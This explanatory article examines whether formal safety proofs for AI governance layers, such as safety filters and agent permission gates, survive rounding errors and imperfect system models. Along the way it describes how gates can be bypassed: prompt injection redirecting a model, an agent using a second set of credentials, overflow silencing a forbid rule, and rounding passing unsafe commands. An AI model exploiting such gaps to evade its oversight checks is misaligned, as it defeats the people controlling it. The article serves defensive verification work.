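# Can a formal safety proof for an AI governance layer be trusted when it assumes exact arithmetic and an exact model?

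## What a safety proof for a governance layer states and what it assumes

A governance layer is software or hardware that checks each action an AI system proposes and permits, changes or blocks it. The AI system, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that issues refunds, is usually too large and irregular to verify directly, but the layer can be small enough to analyse mathematically. Some developers therefore supply a formal proof that no action the layer lets through can lead to an unsafe state. Often a computer has checked the proof step by step.

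Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, or calculation with real numbers and no rounding. They also assume an exact system model, a mathematical description that perfectly matches the controlled system and its surroundings. But the processor that runs the layer stores every number with a limited number of digits, and no model matches the world perfectly. The proof's practical value depends on how much its conclusion changes when these assumptions are slightly false.

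### Safety filters and permission gates

A safety filter is a governance layer that replaces a physical controller's unsafe commands with nearby safe ones. The idea grew out of a broader family of protective systems already used on military aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

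Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) recount this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on building such systems. They divide the control system into a primary controller, which may be a human pilot or a neural network, and a protective mechanism. The primary controller proposes a desired input u_des. The protective mechanism reads the state of the machine and sends on an actual input u_act, which equals u_des whenever u_des is safe. When the F-16 system has to intervene, it switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre. A safety filter like the one that *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes intervenes more gently, by seeking the safe command closest to the one proposed. In both designs the safety proof depends on the mechanism and the physics but not on how the primary controller works, so engineers can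 retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof.

A permission gate does the corresponding job for a software agent, a program in which a large language model decides which tools to call, such as a database query, a payment or an e-mail. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a commercial gate of this kind for general use in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator writes rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and the gate checks every tool call against them, blocking any call that no rule permits. The rules might let a customer-service agent issue refunds below 500 dollars but forbid any refund more than 90 days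 after the order.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check sits outside the model because a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. A malicious sentence in a web page or a tool's reply can redirect the model, and the same sentence would also defeat any rule the model had to enforce on itself. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the product also accepts rules about a session's history as well as the current call, for instance that an approval must come before a transfer or that a running total must stay under a budget. *NOMOS* (2026) automatically compiles written company policies into gates that rely only on facts from real tool results and users' messages, never on the model's own account of events.

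### A theorem with an "if" in it

A safety theorem for either kind of layer has the form of a conditional. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the standard shape in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control physical motion:

pre → [(ctl; env)*] post

Here pre describes the permitted starting states, ctl the controller's action, and env the environment's response. The specification, post, formally defines what counts as safe. The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible execution". The whole line means that if the system starts in a permitted state, post holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. The term ctl normally stands for a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state but not which of them to take.

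*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a similar argument for permission gates. It argues that if the authorization function is correctly implemented, which includes being deterministic and impossible to bypass, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the function denies. Correct implementation is a strong assumption. A complete safety theorem about a running governance layer would state that the specification holds if the system model, the arithmetic, the implementation and the trusted base are all as assumed. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem is still mathematically true but doesn't apply to the layer, which may be safe or unsafe for reasons the proof didn't cover.

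The system model covers everything the proof assumes about the system under control. For a vehicle, that means its equations of motion, the accuracy of its sensors and the behaviour of its surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues state that real systems deviate from their models and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language-model agents that act in the physical world. It proposes that each protective layer carry an explicit contract that pairs an assumption about the layer's surroundings with a property the layer then delivers with a stated probability. A permission gate also has a system model, which includes the assumption that every consequential action passes through the gate. The AWS gate covers only tool traffic that administrators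 have routed through its gateway, so the theorem would not apply to an agent holding a second set of credentials for the same database.

The arithmetic condition is that the layer's calculations give the results the proof assumes. If the proof is about real numbers, this condition is almost never met exactly.

The implementation condition requires the running program to compute the function that the proof describes. Developers can depart from this condition deliberately. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, prove that their filter respects its constraints under bounded disturbances, and also offer a faster learned approximation for hardware with little time to compute. They state that the guarantee applies to the exact formulation. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, if the gate's own code crashes, the original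 tool call goes ahead so that legitimate work isn't blocked. That may be sensible engineering, but a theorem about a function that always returns "allow" or "reject" does not account for a crash, so it could not cover the layer as built.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the proof to apply. A clear example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that extends to its C code and, on some processors, to the binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly for the ARM processor, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as its formal model predicts, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The underlying logic must also be consistent, and the proof assistant, the program that checked the proof, must have checked it correctly. On some architectures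 the compiler is no longer on the list, because a separate tool now verifies its output. The project's developers think the logic and the proof assistant are much less likely to cause trouble than the hardware and low-level code. They present the list as a benefit, because a reviewer can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines.

Even when all of this holds, the theorem is only as good as the specification. The seL4 project warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. Specifications also contain mistakes. AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, where the author meant "or". A gate that enforced this rule correctly would never approve a refund under it. Automated analysis can catch this kind of contradiction, but catching a rule that is consistent and wrong requires a person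 who knows what was intended.

### A robot and a wall

A small example from Teuber and colleagues makes the conditions concrete. A robot moves along a corridor toward a wall at distance p. At the start of each control cycle it measures p and picks a speed v, which it holds until the next cycle begins. No cycle lasts longer than T. The robot may pick any speed that satisfies

v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0.

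The specification requires p ≥ 0 at all times. If the wall is 3 metres away and T is half a second, the rule allows any speed up to 6 metres per second. The rule is a control envelope because it leaves open which of those speeds the robot takes.

In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall, and the proof is an induction over control cycles. Suppose the robot starts with p ≥ 0, and suppose that it has reached the start of some cycle at a distance p_k ≥ 0. It has at least one legal choice, because v = 0 satisfies both inequalities. Whatever legal speed it picks, its distance from the wall after a time t in that cycle is p_k − tv. The cycle lasts no longer than T, so t ≤ T, and since v is not negative, tv ≤ Tv. Therefore

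p_k − tv ≥ p_k − Tv ≥ 0.

The robot does not cross the wall during the cycle, and it starts the next cycle at a distance of at least 0, so the same reasoning applies to that cycle and every later one.

In the formal statement of this example, pre is the starting condition p ≥ 0, ctl is the rule for v, env is the motion during a cycle, and post is p ≥ 0. The proof holds whether a neural network or a random-number generator chooses v, as long as the choice obeys the rule.

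The proof assumes an exact model and exact arithmetic. The model is the expression p_k − tv, which is correct only if the wheels deliver exactly the speed v, the sensor reports exactly the distance p, the wall stays where it is and no cycle overruns. The final "≥ 0" also depends on the arithmetic, because the robot must have evaluated p − Tv correctly before it accepted v. The rule has no safety margin, so a robot that picks the highest allowed speed and holds it for a full cycle arrives at exactly p = 0. Close to the wall, even a tiny error in v can cause a collision.

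### Barrier functions

Most safety filters extend this reasoning to machines with many moving parts with the help of a barrier function. Let x be the state of the machine, such as its position and velocity, and u the input, such as its acceleration. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, with h(x) ≥ 0 for the safe states and h(x) < 0 for the rest. A state counts as safe only if the controller can still prevent damage indefinitely from that state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but is already unsafe because it can no longer avoid the wall.

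Suppose the system model has the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the machine moves by itself and g how the input affects it. The rate at which h changes is then

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u,

where ∇h, the gradient, collects the slopes of h in each direction. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), with α some increasing function for which α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, the right-hand side is 0 and h may not fall at all. Under standard smoothness conditions, a machine that starts with h ≥ 0 then never leaves the safe set.

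At a fixed state, everything in this requirement except u is a known number. Collecting the terms gives

a·u ≥ b, with a = ∇h(x)g(x) and b = −∇h(x)·f(x) − α(h(x)).

The filter computes the input closest to u_des that satisfies this inequality. If u_des already satisfies it, the filter leaves u_des unchanged. Otherwise, if the inputs have no other limits, the filter returns u_des + a(b − a·u_des)/‖a‖², the nearest point on the boundary of the permitted region.

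In one of the tutorial's examples, a vehicle approaches an obstacle. Its position x₁ is 0 at the obstacle and negative before it, its velocity is x₂, and its acceleration u can range from −1 to 1. Full braking stops it within a distance of x₂²/2, so while it is approaching, h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² is at least 0 exactly when braking still suffices. Differentiating gives a = −2x₂ and b = 2x₂ − α(h). With α(h) = h and the vehicle two units from the obstacle at a speed of 1, h = 3, a = −2 and b = −1, so the inequality becomes −2u ≥ −1, or u ≤ 0.5. If the primary controller commands full acceleration, the filter reduces it to 0.5. Full braking, u = −1, satisfies the inequality in every safe approaching state, so the filter always has an allowed command there, which it needs to protect the vehicle.

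The robot's rule fits the same pattern. If h = p, then dh/dt = −v, and choosing α(h) = h/T makes the barrier inequality −v ≥ −p/T, which is equivalent to p − Tv ≥ 0. Barrier theory in this form assumes that the filter re-evaluates its inequality at every instant, while a real controller does so once per cycle. For the robot, the induction over cycles removes the need for that assumption.

### Calculation with a fixed number of digits

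Hardware evaluates inequalities like these in finite precision, usually in floating point. A floating-point number is a whole number with a limited number of digits, multiplied by a power of a base, almost always 2. Higham's *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) points out that, as a result, representable numbers are not evenly spaced. The gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216 has an exact representation, but between 2^24 and 2^25 only even whole numbers do.

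When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the machine rounds it, and the difference between the exact and rounded results is the rounding error. By default the machine rounds to the nearer number, or in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is even. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard model that most error analysis relies on. In this model, unless the result is too large or too small for the format, each basic operation returns the exact answer multiplied by (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff. For the 32-bit format the unit roundoff is 2^−24, or about 6 parts in 100 million.

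Fixed point is the main alternative to floating point, especially on small embedded devices. It keeps the exponent constant, so representable numbers are evenly spaced but cover only a narrow range. Truncating a value to k binary digits after the point introduces an error of at most 2^−k, whatever the size of the value.

Finite arithmetic also affects permission gates, mostly through the limited range of their numbers. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, as AWS's *Limitations* notes, and offers 64-bit whole numbers and decimals with four places after the point. The Cedar documentation warns that a calculation outside the range produces an error and that the gate ignores any policy that produces one, so a "forbid" rule may fail to block. The language model can supply a tool call's arguments, so an amount could exceed the range even though ordinary refunds will not reach nine quintillion dollars.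 A proof that treated amounts as unbounded whole numbers would miss this failure.

The unit roundoff limits the error of one operation. It does not limit the error of a sum in proportion to the sum's final value, and the test a·u ≥ b is a sum. Take a filter with b = 0 and three inputs, each equal to 1, and let a be (−2^24, −1, 2^24). The filter must check whether

−2^24 − 1 + 2^24 ≥ 0.

The exact value is −1, so the filter should reject the command. In 32-bit floating point, a machine working from left to right first computes −16,777,216 − 1 = −16,777,217. That number needs 25 binary digits, so it has to be rounded. Its representable neighbours, −16,777,216 and −16,777,218, are equally close, and the tie-breaking rule selects −16,777,216. Adding 2^24 then gives 0, which passes the test "at least 0", and the filter lets through a command that violates the barrier condition. The machine followed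 the rules of floating-point arithmetic throughout. The single rounding introduced a relative error of 1 in 16,777,217, just inside the unit roundoff, and the last addition cancelled the large terms but not the error.

The result depends on the order of the terms. If the machine adds −2^24 and 2^24 first and then subtracts 1, it gets −1 and rejects the command. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, reverse the signs in this sum to get 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. They also observe that rounding can turn a neural network's negative output into zero, so that it passes a test for non-negative values. The same problem occurs in the 64-bit format at 2^53. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format designed for machine learning with 8 significant bits, it occurs at 256, where −256 − 1 + 256 comes to 0 if the hardware rounds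 each step to that format.

Programmers do not always control the order of operations. The Fortran standard lets a compiler replace an expression with a mathematically equivalent one, and on parallel hardware the order may change from one run to the next. C compilers may also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once, which can make x·x − x·x differ from zero. Boldo and colleagues say that manufacturers often document the arithmetic of machine-learning processors so poorly that it is very difficult to prove anything about an algorithm running on them.

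The same error occurs with much smaller numbers, because only the ratio between the terms matters. Dividing every term by 2^24 gives −1 − 2^−24 + 1, which the machine also computes as 0, although the exact value is about −0.00000006. For a robot that measures distance in metres, this is far too small for its sensors to detect. But the induction over control cycles requires p − Tv ≥ 0, so any negative value, however small, invalidates that step of the proof.

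## When a proof over real numbers survives small errors

The corridor robot's rule, v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0, has a correct proof, but a small steady error in speed can still drive the robot into the wall. Suppose the robot stands 0.01 metres from the wall, every cycle lasts T = 0.1 seconds, and the actual speed always exceeds the chosen one by 10^−6 metres per second. Even if the robot always chooses v = 0, the lowest speed the rule allows, it moves forward by 0.1 × 10^−6 = 10^−7 metres per cycle. It reaches the wall after 0.01/10^−7 = 10^5 cycles, or 10,000 seconds (under three hours), and the next cycle takes it to p < 0.

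Stopping earlier only delays the collision. From one metre away, the same error brings the robot to the wall in about eleven and a half days. Teuber and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule's ban on negative speeds, which means the robot can never regain distance lost to an error. For any starting distance p and any constant speed error δ > 0, the robot crosses the wall once it has run for more than p/(Tδ) full cycles.

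A processor stores 0 exactly, so a hand-written command to stop would involve no rounding error. But a neural network computes its speed command through thousands of rounded operations, and a motor may creep even when the command is exactly 0. Errors also don't have to cancel out over time, because a bound on their size does not prevent a badly calibrated motor from erring in the same direction in every cycle.

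The slow creep also shows why it matters how much time a guarantee covers. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* had already combined safety analysis with fixed-point errors, but Teuber and colleagues note that its guarantees cover only a limited period. An analysis of the robot's first hour would correctly show no collision, because the robot would still be 6.4 millimetres from the wall.

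### The repaired rule

The repair lets the robot reverse. Let Vmax be its top speed in either direction, and let δ be a bound on the speed error, so that the actual speed is v + ε with |ε| ≤ δ. The robot may now choose any v with

−Vmax ≤ v ≤ Vmax and p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

The proof is again an induction over control cycles. Suppose a cycle starts at a distance p_k ≥ 0. The robot has a legal choice, v = −δ, because p_k − T(−δ + δ) = p_k ≥ 0. This requires only that δ is no larger than Vmax. Now take any legal v and any error ε within the bound. After a time t ≤ T, the distance is p_k − t(v + ε). If v + ε is zero or negative, the robot has stood still or backed away, so the distance is at least p_k. If v + ε is positive, then

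t(v + ε) ≤ T(v + ε) ≤ T(v + δ) ≤ p_k,

so the distance is still at least 0. The next cycle therefore also starts at a distance of at least 0, and the argument repeats.

With δ = 10^−6, a robot that touches the wall must choose a speed of −10^−6 metres per second or lower. If it chooses exactly that, its actual speed lies between −2 × 10^−6 and 0, so it backs away or stands still. Away from the wall, the repair barely changes the speed limit. At a distance of 0.01 metres, the limit drops from 0.1 to 0.099999 metres per second.

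The bound δ can also cover rounding in the test itself. Suppose rounding makes the robot accept a speed that is too high by up to η, and its wheels add an error of up to e. The proof still holds if δ ≥ η + e.

### Proofs with a margin and proofs without one

Both rules have valid proofs in exact arithmetic, but only the repaired rule has a margin. Under the old rule, a robot at p = 0 can choose only v = 0, which leaves no margin. Under the repaired rule, every legal speed leaves a margin of at least Tδ, which equals the distance that the worst error can use up in one cycle.

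The margin has to be available again at the start of every cycle. The robot that stopped a metre from the wall had plenty of distance to spare, but it could not recover the distance that errors used up. Tightening its old rule to p − Tv ≥ c, for some reserve c > 0, would not have helped, because once the robot had drifted closer than c, no permitted speed, including 0, would have satisfied the rule.

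When a barrier-function filter changes an input, the new input normally lies exactly on the boundary a·u = b, which leaves no margin for error. The corrected acceleration of 0.5 in the earlier vehicle example was such a case. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) give an algorithm that finds the closest permitted input in a finite number of steps when the actuators have limits, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They prove it correct in exact arithmetic, but warn that rounding can still give a·u − b the wrong sign.

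An engineer can add a margin by tightening the condition. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does this for a controller that acts in discrete steps. Write h for the barrier function and f̂(x, u) for the next state that the system model predicts. The filter then requires

h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where c ≥ 0 is the margin and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly h may fall. If the model overstates the next value of h by no more than c, the true next value is still at least (1 − γ)h(x), and the machine stays in the safe set. This works only while some input satisfies the tightened condition, which is the requirement that the tightened one-way robot failed.

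A margin also affects what a computer can decide, even one with unlimited memory. If a machine compares two different real numbers by calculating them more and more precisely, it eventually determines which is larger. If the numbers are equal, it may run forever, because no finite precision excludes a tiny difference. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, use a logic in which every proof yields a strategy that a computer can carry out. In that logic they cannot assume that one of f < g, f = g and f > g always holds. They can use the weaker statement "f < g + δ or f > g", because its two cases overlap and a good enough approximation is enough to establish one of them. The guarantee is then weaker too, with a car stopping within some distance ε of its goal instead of exactly on it. They also prove an exact version for their example of a car on a straight road, so a computable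 strategy does not always need a margin.

### Robustness as a game

Teuber and colleagues turn the repair into a general definition by treating control as a game. One player, Demon, picks the controller's actions and tries to keep the system safe. The other, Angel, picks the errors and the environment's behaviour and tries to cause a violation. The study's title refers to these players as "good Demon" and "bad Angel". Their names come from game logic, where Angel by default makes every choice a program leaves open.

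An ordinary safety proof corresponds to a game in which Demon makes no choices. Angel picks the controller's actions as well as the environment's, so every action in the control envelope has to be safe. But the proof assumes that the system carries out each action exactly. For robustness, Demon takes over the controller's choices while Angel gains the power to introduce errors. A control envelope is robust if Demon has a winning strategy in the game

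pre → [(angel_pre; ctl^d; angel_post; env)*] post.

Each round has four moves. In angel_pre, Angel distorts what the sensors report. In ctl^d, Demon chooses an action that the envelope allows; the superscript d marks that the choice passes to Demon. Angel then distorts the action in angel_post and controls the physical motion in env. To model an error in the robot's distance sensor, the program stores the true distance, changes the reading by at most δ_p, runs the controller, and restores the true distance before the robot moves. Angel also decides how many rounds to play, so Demon has to keep the system safe after every round.

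The definition requires only one good action in each reachable state, so a robust envelope may still contain actions that become dangerous under error. For example, a robot might follow the old condition p − Tv ≥ 0 but also be allowed to reverse. Demon has a winning strategy because the robot can back away from the wall, but the robot can also choose a speed with no margin and crash. The repaired rule excludes such speeds by including δ in its condition.

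If Angel cannot introduce any errors, robustness reduces to liveness, the property that the controller never runs out of allowed actions. Liveness must be checked separately because an ordinary safety proof shows only that the system is safe after every possible execution, which is true even if the envelope allows no executions.

### A condition that a solver can decide

No algorithm can solve every game of this kind. Teuber and colleagues therefore give a simpler condition that implies robustness. Let inv be the invariant from the original proof, the property that holds at the start of every cycle, such as p ≥ 0 for the robot. Let ctrl(x, y) mean that the envelope allows the step from state x to state y. Let sense and act describe the possible errors in sensing and in action. The envelope is robust if

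∀x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃: inv(x₀) ∧ sense(x₀, x₁) → ctrl(x₁, x₂) ∧ (act(x₂, x₃) → ctrl(x₀, x₃)).

Here x₀ is the true state, x₁ the state as the sensors report it, x₂ the result of the controller's choice, and x₃ the result after an error in carrying it out. The formula requires that for every true state and every reading, the controller has an allowed action that remains allowed in the true state after any error. The original proof shows that every allowed action is safe when carried out exactly, so it also covers the action that results from the error, and the method can reuse it without analysing the physics again.

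The formula for ctrl comes from a tool originally built to generate runtime monitors from proofs in differential dynamic logic. The resulting condition contains only real numbers, arithmetic and comparisons. Algorithms can decide every statement of this kind, but the running time of a standard one grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

The condition is easy to solve by hand for the robot. The rule with reversing and without δ is −Vmax ≤ v ≤ Vmax and p − Tv ≥ 0. If the sensor is exact, the hardest case is p = 0. The distorted speed v + ε must not be positive, so v ≤ −δ. It must also stay within the speed limit, so v ≥ −Vmax + δ. A suitable v exists exactly when δ ≤ Vmax/2, the bound that Teuber and colleagues prove. For the one-way rule, the lower speed limit is 0 instead of −Vmax. The robot would need both v ≤ −δ and v ≥ δ, which is impossible for any positive δ. The theorem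 prover KeYmaera X confirmed with a counterexample that the one-way rule is not robust.

They also consider a corridor with a second wall at distance W from the first. The robot must then land between the walls whatever the error. An error can shift its position by up to Tδ in either direction, so the corridor must be at least 2Tδ wide, which means Tδ ≤ W/2.

A failed check does not always mean that the envelope is fragile. The induction for the repaired rule needed only δ ≤ Vmax, twice the bound above, because a robot that reverses slightly faster than its nominal limit is in no danger from the wall. The condition still fails in this case because the distorted speed falls outside the envelope. The solver may also find a counterexample in a state that the system can never reach. Teuber and colleagues observe that a more precise invariant could exclude that state. They add that many published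 proofs let the system start anywhere in the invariant region, so any counterexample is genuine relative to the actions the envelope allows.

### From a rule to a neural network

Robustness shows that a good action exists, but a particular controller might not choose it. To verify a neural network, Teuber and colleagues extend VerSAILLE, a method that *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) developed for exact arithmetic. VerSAILLE starts from an envelope with a safety proof and checks that the network picks an action the envelope allows in every state satisfying the invariant. The envelope's proof then applies to the network for an unlimited time.

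The version with errors requires that

∀x₀ ∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∀x₃: inv(x₀) ∧ sense(x₀, x₁) ∧ net(x₁, x₂) ∧ act(x₂, x₃) → ctrl(x₀, x₃),

where net(x₁, x₂) means that the network responds to the reading x₁ with x₂. The "there exists" of the earlier condition has become "for all", because the network has already fixed the action. The new formula also removes an unrealistic advantage. In the game, Demon may use the true state when choosing an action, while a network sees only the sensor reading.

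Teuber and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula in place of a network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, this controller is safe in exact arithmetic but has no margin at the wall, where p = 0 gives v = 10 − 10 = 0 and the robot stops exactly. The paper then sets M = 9.5 and T = 1, and allows errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. The worst case is again p = 0. If the sensor reports 0.25 there, the controller chooses 9.5 − 100/10.25, or about −0.256. Adding the largest speed error gives about −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall. KeYmaera X proved the controller safe for all distances from 0 to 100, in corridors with one wall and with two.

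The proof gives an error bound, and the engineer then needs a program that meets it. Daisy, a tool that generates fixed-point code, calculates a guaranteed upper limit on a program's total rounding error. It first increases the number of bits for all variables until the limit falls below the target, then looks for variables that need fewer. For the robot's controller, a version with 32 bits throughout has a rounding error of at most 5.37 × 10^−6 and takes 68 processor cycles. The proof allows an error nearly 50,000 times larger, so Daisy could produce a version with at most 17 bits that takes 30 cycles.

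In this example, the margin more than halves the running time. The sum of the rounding error and the motor error has to stay within the bound of 0.25, so allowing 0.25 for rounding leaves no allowance for motor error.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks for adaptive cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. In the cruise-control model, a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the controller sets the follower's relative acceleration, anywhere between full braking, −B, and full acceleration, A. The exact-arithmetic envelope came from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer. Its invariant requires the distance p to be positive and to satisfy

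2Bp ≥ v²,

where v is the relative speed. If the cars are approaching each other, this means that full braking can still prevent a crash.

This envelope was not robust. At the edge of the invariant, where 2Bp = v², the follower avoids a crash only if it brakes at exactly B. In the 2024 study, B is 100. At a relative speed of 100, the invariant allows a distance of 50, because 100²/(2 × 100) = 50. If the brakes deliver 99 instead, the car needs 100²/(2 × 99), or about 50.5, so it hits the car in front. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the car would execute its strongest braking command perfectly.

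They revised the envelope and proved the new version both safe and robust. One general way to add a margin to such a rule is to calculate the stopping distance with B − δ instead of B. Keeping a greater distance could not help the one-way robot, but it can help here because a car can fall back from the one ahead and regain distance lost to an error.

The revised rule allowed a proof for a network with 256 nodes and more than 12,000 parameters, with acceleration errors of up to 1.0. An error of 1.0 is 1 percent of full braking on the 2024 study's scale.

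A second cruise-control network chooses whether to brake fully, keep the current relative speed, or accelerate fully. It calculates a score for each action and takes the highest. Where two scores are almost equal, a tiny error can switch the car from braking to accelerating, and no level of precision eliminates these near-ties. The verifier therefore has to show that wherever an error can change the choice, the alternative is also safe. If an error can shift each score by 0.01, two actions can change places wherever their scores are within 0.02 of each other. Teuber and colleagues proved this network safe for errors of up to 0.01.

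The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft. A separate network handles each previous advisory. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had analysed eight of these networks in exact arithmetic for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and had proved only two safe, those that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend". In one case where another network fails, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, but the network then advises a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

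Teuber and colleagues proved that the two safe networks are robust to errors of up to 25^−3, or 0.000064. The result also shows that the original aircraft envelope has some robustness, because a network that stays safe under error is a winning strategy for Demon. Teuber and colleagues describe this robustness as limited. The proof covers only very small errors and the situations that the two networks handle.

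The results for the four networks were as follows.

| Network | Error bound | Verification, exact | Verification with errors | Code generation | Bits per variable if uniform | Processor cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 32 | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 0.000064 | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 1.73 h | 42 | 655 |
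| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 0.000064 | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 42 | 656 |

The cycle counts are for the final code, where different variables have different numbers of bits. They come from the hardware compiler, not from measurements on a physical chip. At a clock rate of 100 megahertz, for example, even the slowest network would respond in less than 7 microseconds.

Allowing for errors made verification of the continuous network take more than four times as long, though it still took under ten minutes and only has to be done once. Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead to verification, which is fair for the three-action network. Mixed precision saved much less than in the robot example. Varying the number of bits reduced total bit usage by 2 to 6 percent, and only the three-action network ran any faster, by 0.69 percent.

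These networks are tiny by current standards. The largest has 270 nodes, and in the worst case the underlying verifier's running time doubles with each additional node. The method therefore suits a small controller, or a small governance layer around a large controller, but it could not verify a large language model directly.

### The error bound and the system model

The theorem holds only if the stated error bound is true. Daisy calculates the rounding part of that bound from the program and the permitted range of its inputs. The proof assumes the limits on sensor and motor errors, which have to come from measurements or manufacturers' specifications. The margin beyond the bound can be small. In the worst case, the robot's controller set a speed of −0.256, so a speed error of 0.26 instead of 0.25 would drive a robot that was already at the wall into it.

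The theorem also assumes a correct system model. The proofs describe physical motion with exact equations, and robustness covers only the errors that an engineer has written into the game. The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so a proof about the follower's rounding errors doesn't cover what happens if that car brakes hard. Similarly, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer found near-collisions in encounters with climbing or descending aircraft, even for the two networks they had proved safe in level flight. Allowing for rounding cannot extend the guarantee to those encounters, because an error of zero is always within the bound and the exact networks already fail there.

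The method also needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe in exact arithmetic. *CESAR* (2023) describes how to generate such envelopes automatically. In its example, a train may always brake but may accelerate only if the end of its permitted track is far enough away, and the CESAR method derives the formula for "far enough". An envelope that allows as much as possible is useful to a controller, but it tends to include states from which only a perfectly executed action is safe. The original cruise-control envelope had this weakness, which its proof in exact arithmetic did not reveal.

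## Safety rules proved in finite-precision arithmetic

A robust control envelope keeps a system safe despite any error below a stated bound, but a developer still has to show that the running program's rounding errors stay below that bound. Some developers have therefore proved safety rules directly for machine arithmetic. This matters because a rule can be correctly proved over the real numbers while the corresponding floating-point statement is false, as happened with one rule for AI-run research.

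### An error budget for AI-run research

An AI system that tests thousands of scientific hypotheses will report many effects that don't exist. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually accept any result with a p-value of 0.05 or less. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true. Under this usual practice, 41 percent of the reported discoveries were false.

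Sargsyan's remedy is a governance layer that sets the threshold for each test and decides whether the result counts as a discovery. Its programming interface offers no way to run a test without counting it against an error budget. In the simulation, the share of discoveries that were false fell to 1.1 percent, against a target of 5 percent, but the share of real effects detected also fell, from 64 percent to 29 percent.

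The layer follows a published rule named LORD. Let α be the target rate, W₀ the initial budget (between 0 and α), and γ₁, γ₂, … a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The threshold for test t is

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) Σ γ_{t−τ},

where the sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries. A result counts as a discovery if its p-value is at most α_t. Each test reduces the budget by α_t, and each discovery adds a reward of α − W₀. The layer must never spend more than it has, so α_t must not exceed the budget left after the previous test.

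Over the real numbers, the rule never overspends. It spends the initial budget W₀ in instalments γ₁W₀, γ₂W₀ and so on, and spends each reward in the same proportions, so the instalments from the budget or any reward never add up to more than the original amount. Sargsyan proved in Lean that the thresholds add up to at most α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. If the p-values are valid, the expected number of false discoveries equals the expected spending on hypotheses that are false, so limiting spending also limits false discoveries.

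Rounding becomes a problem when the weights add up to 1 within a finite number of tests. Suppose there are two weights and the first test finds nothing. The first test uses γ₁W₀ of the budget and leaves W₀ − γ₁W₀. The second uses γ₂W₀, which in exact arithmetic is all that is left. The inequality holds with no margin, so rounding can reverse it. According to Sargsyan, the computed threshold can then exceed the computed budget by one unit in the last place, the gap between neighbouring machine numbers.

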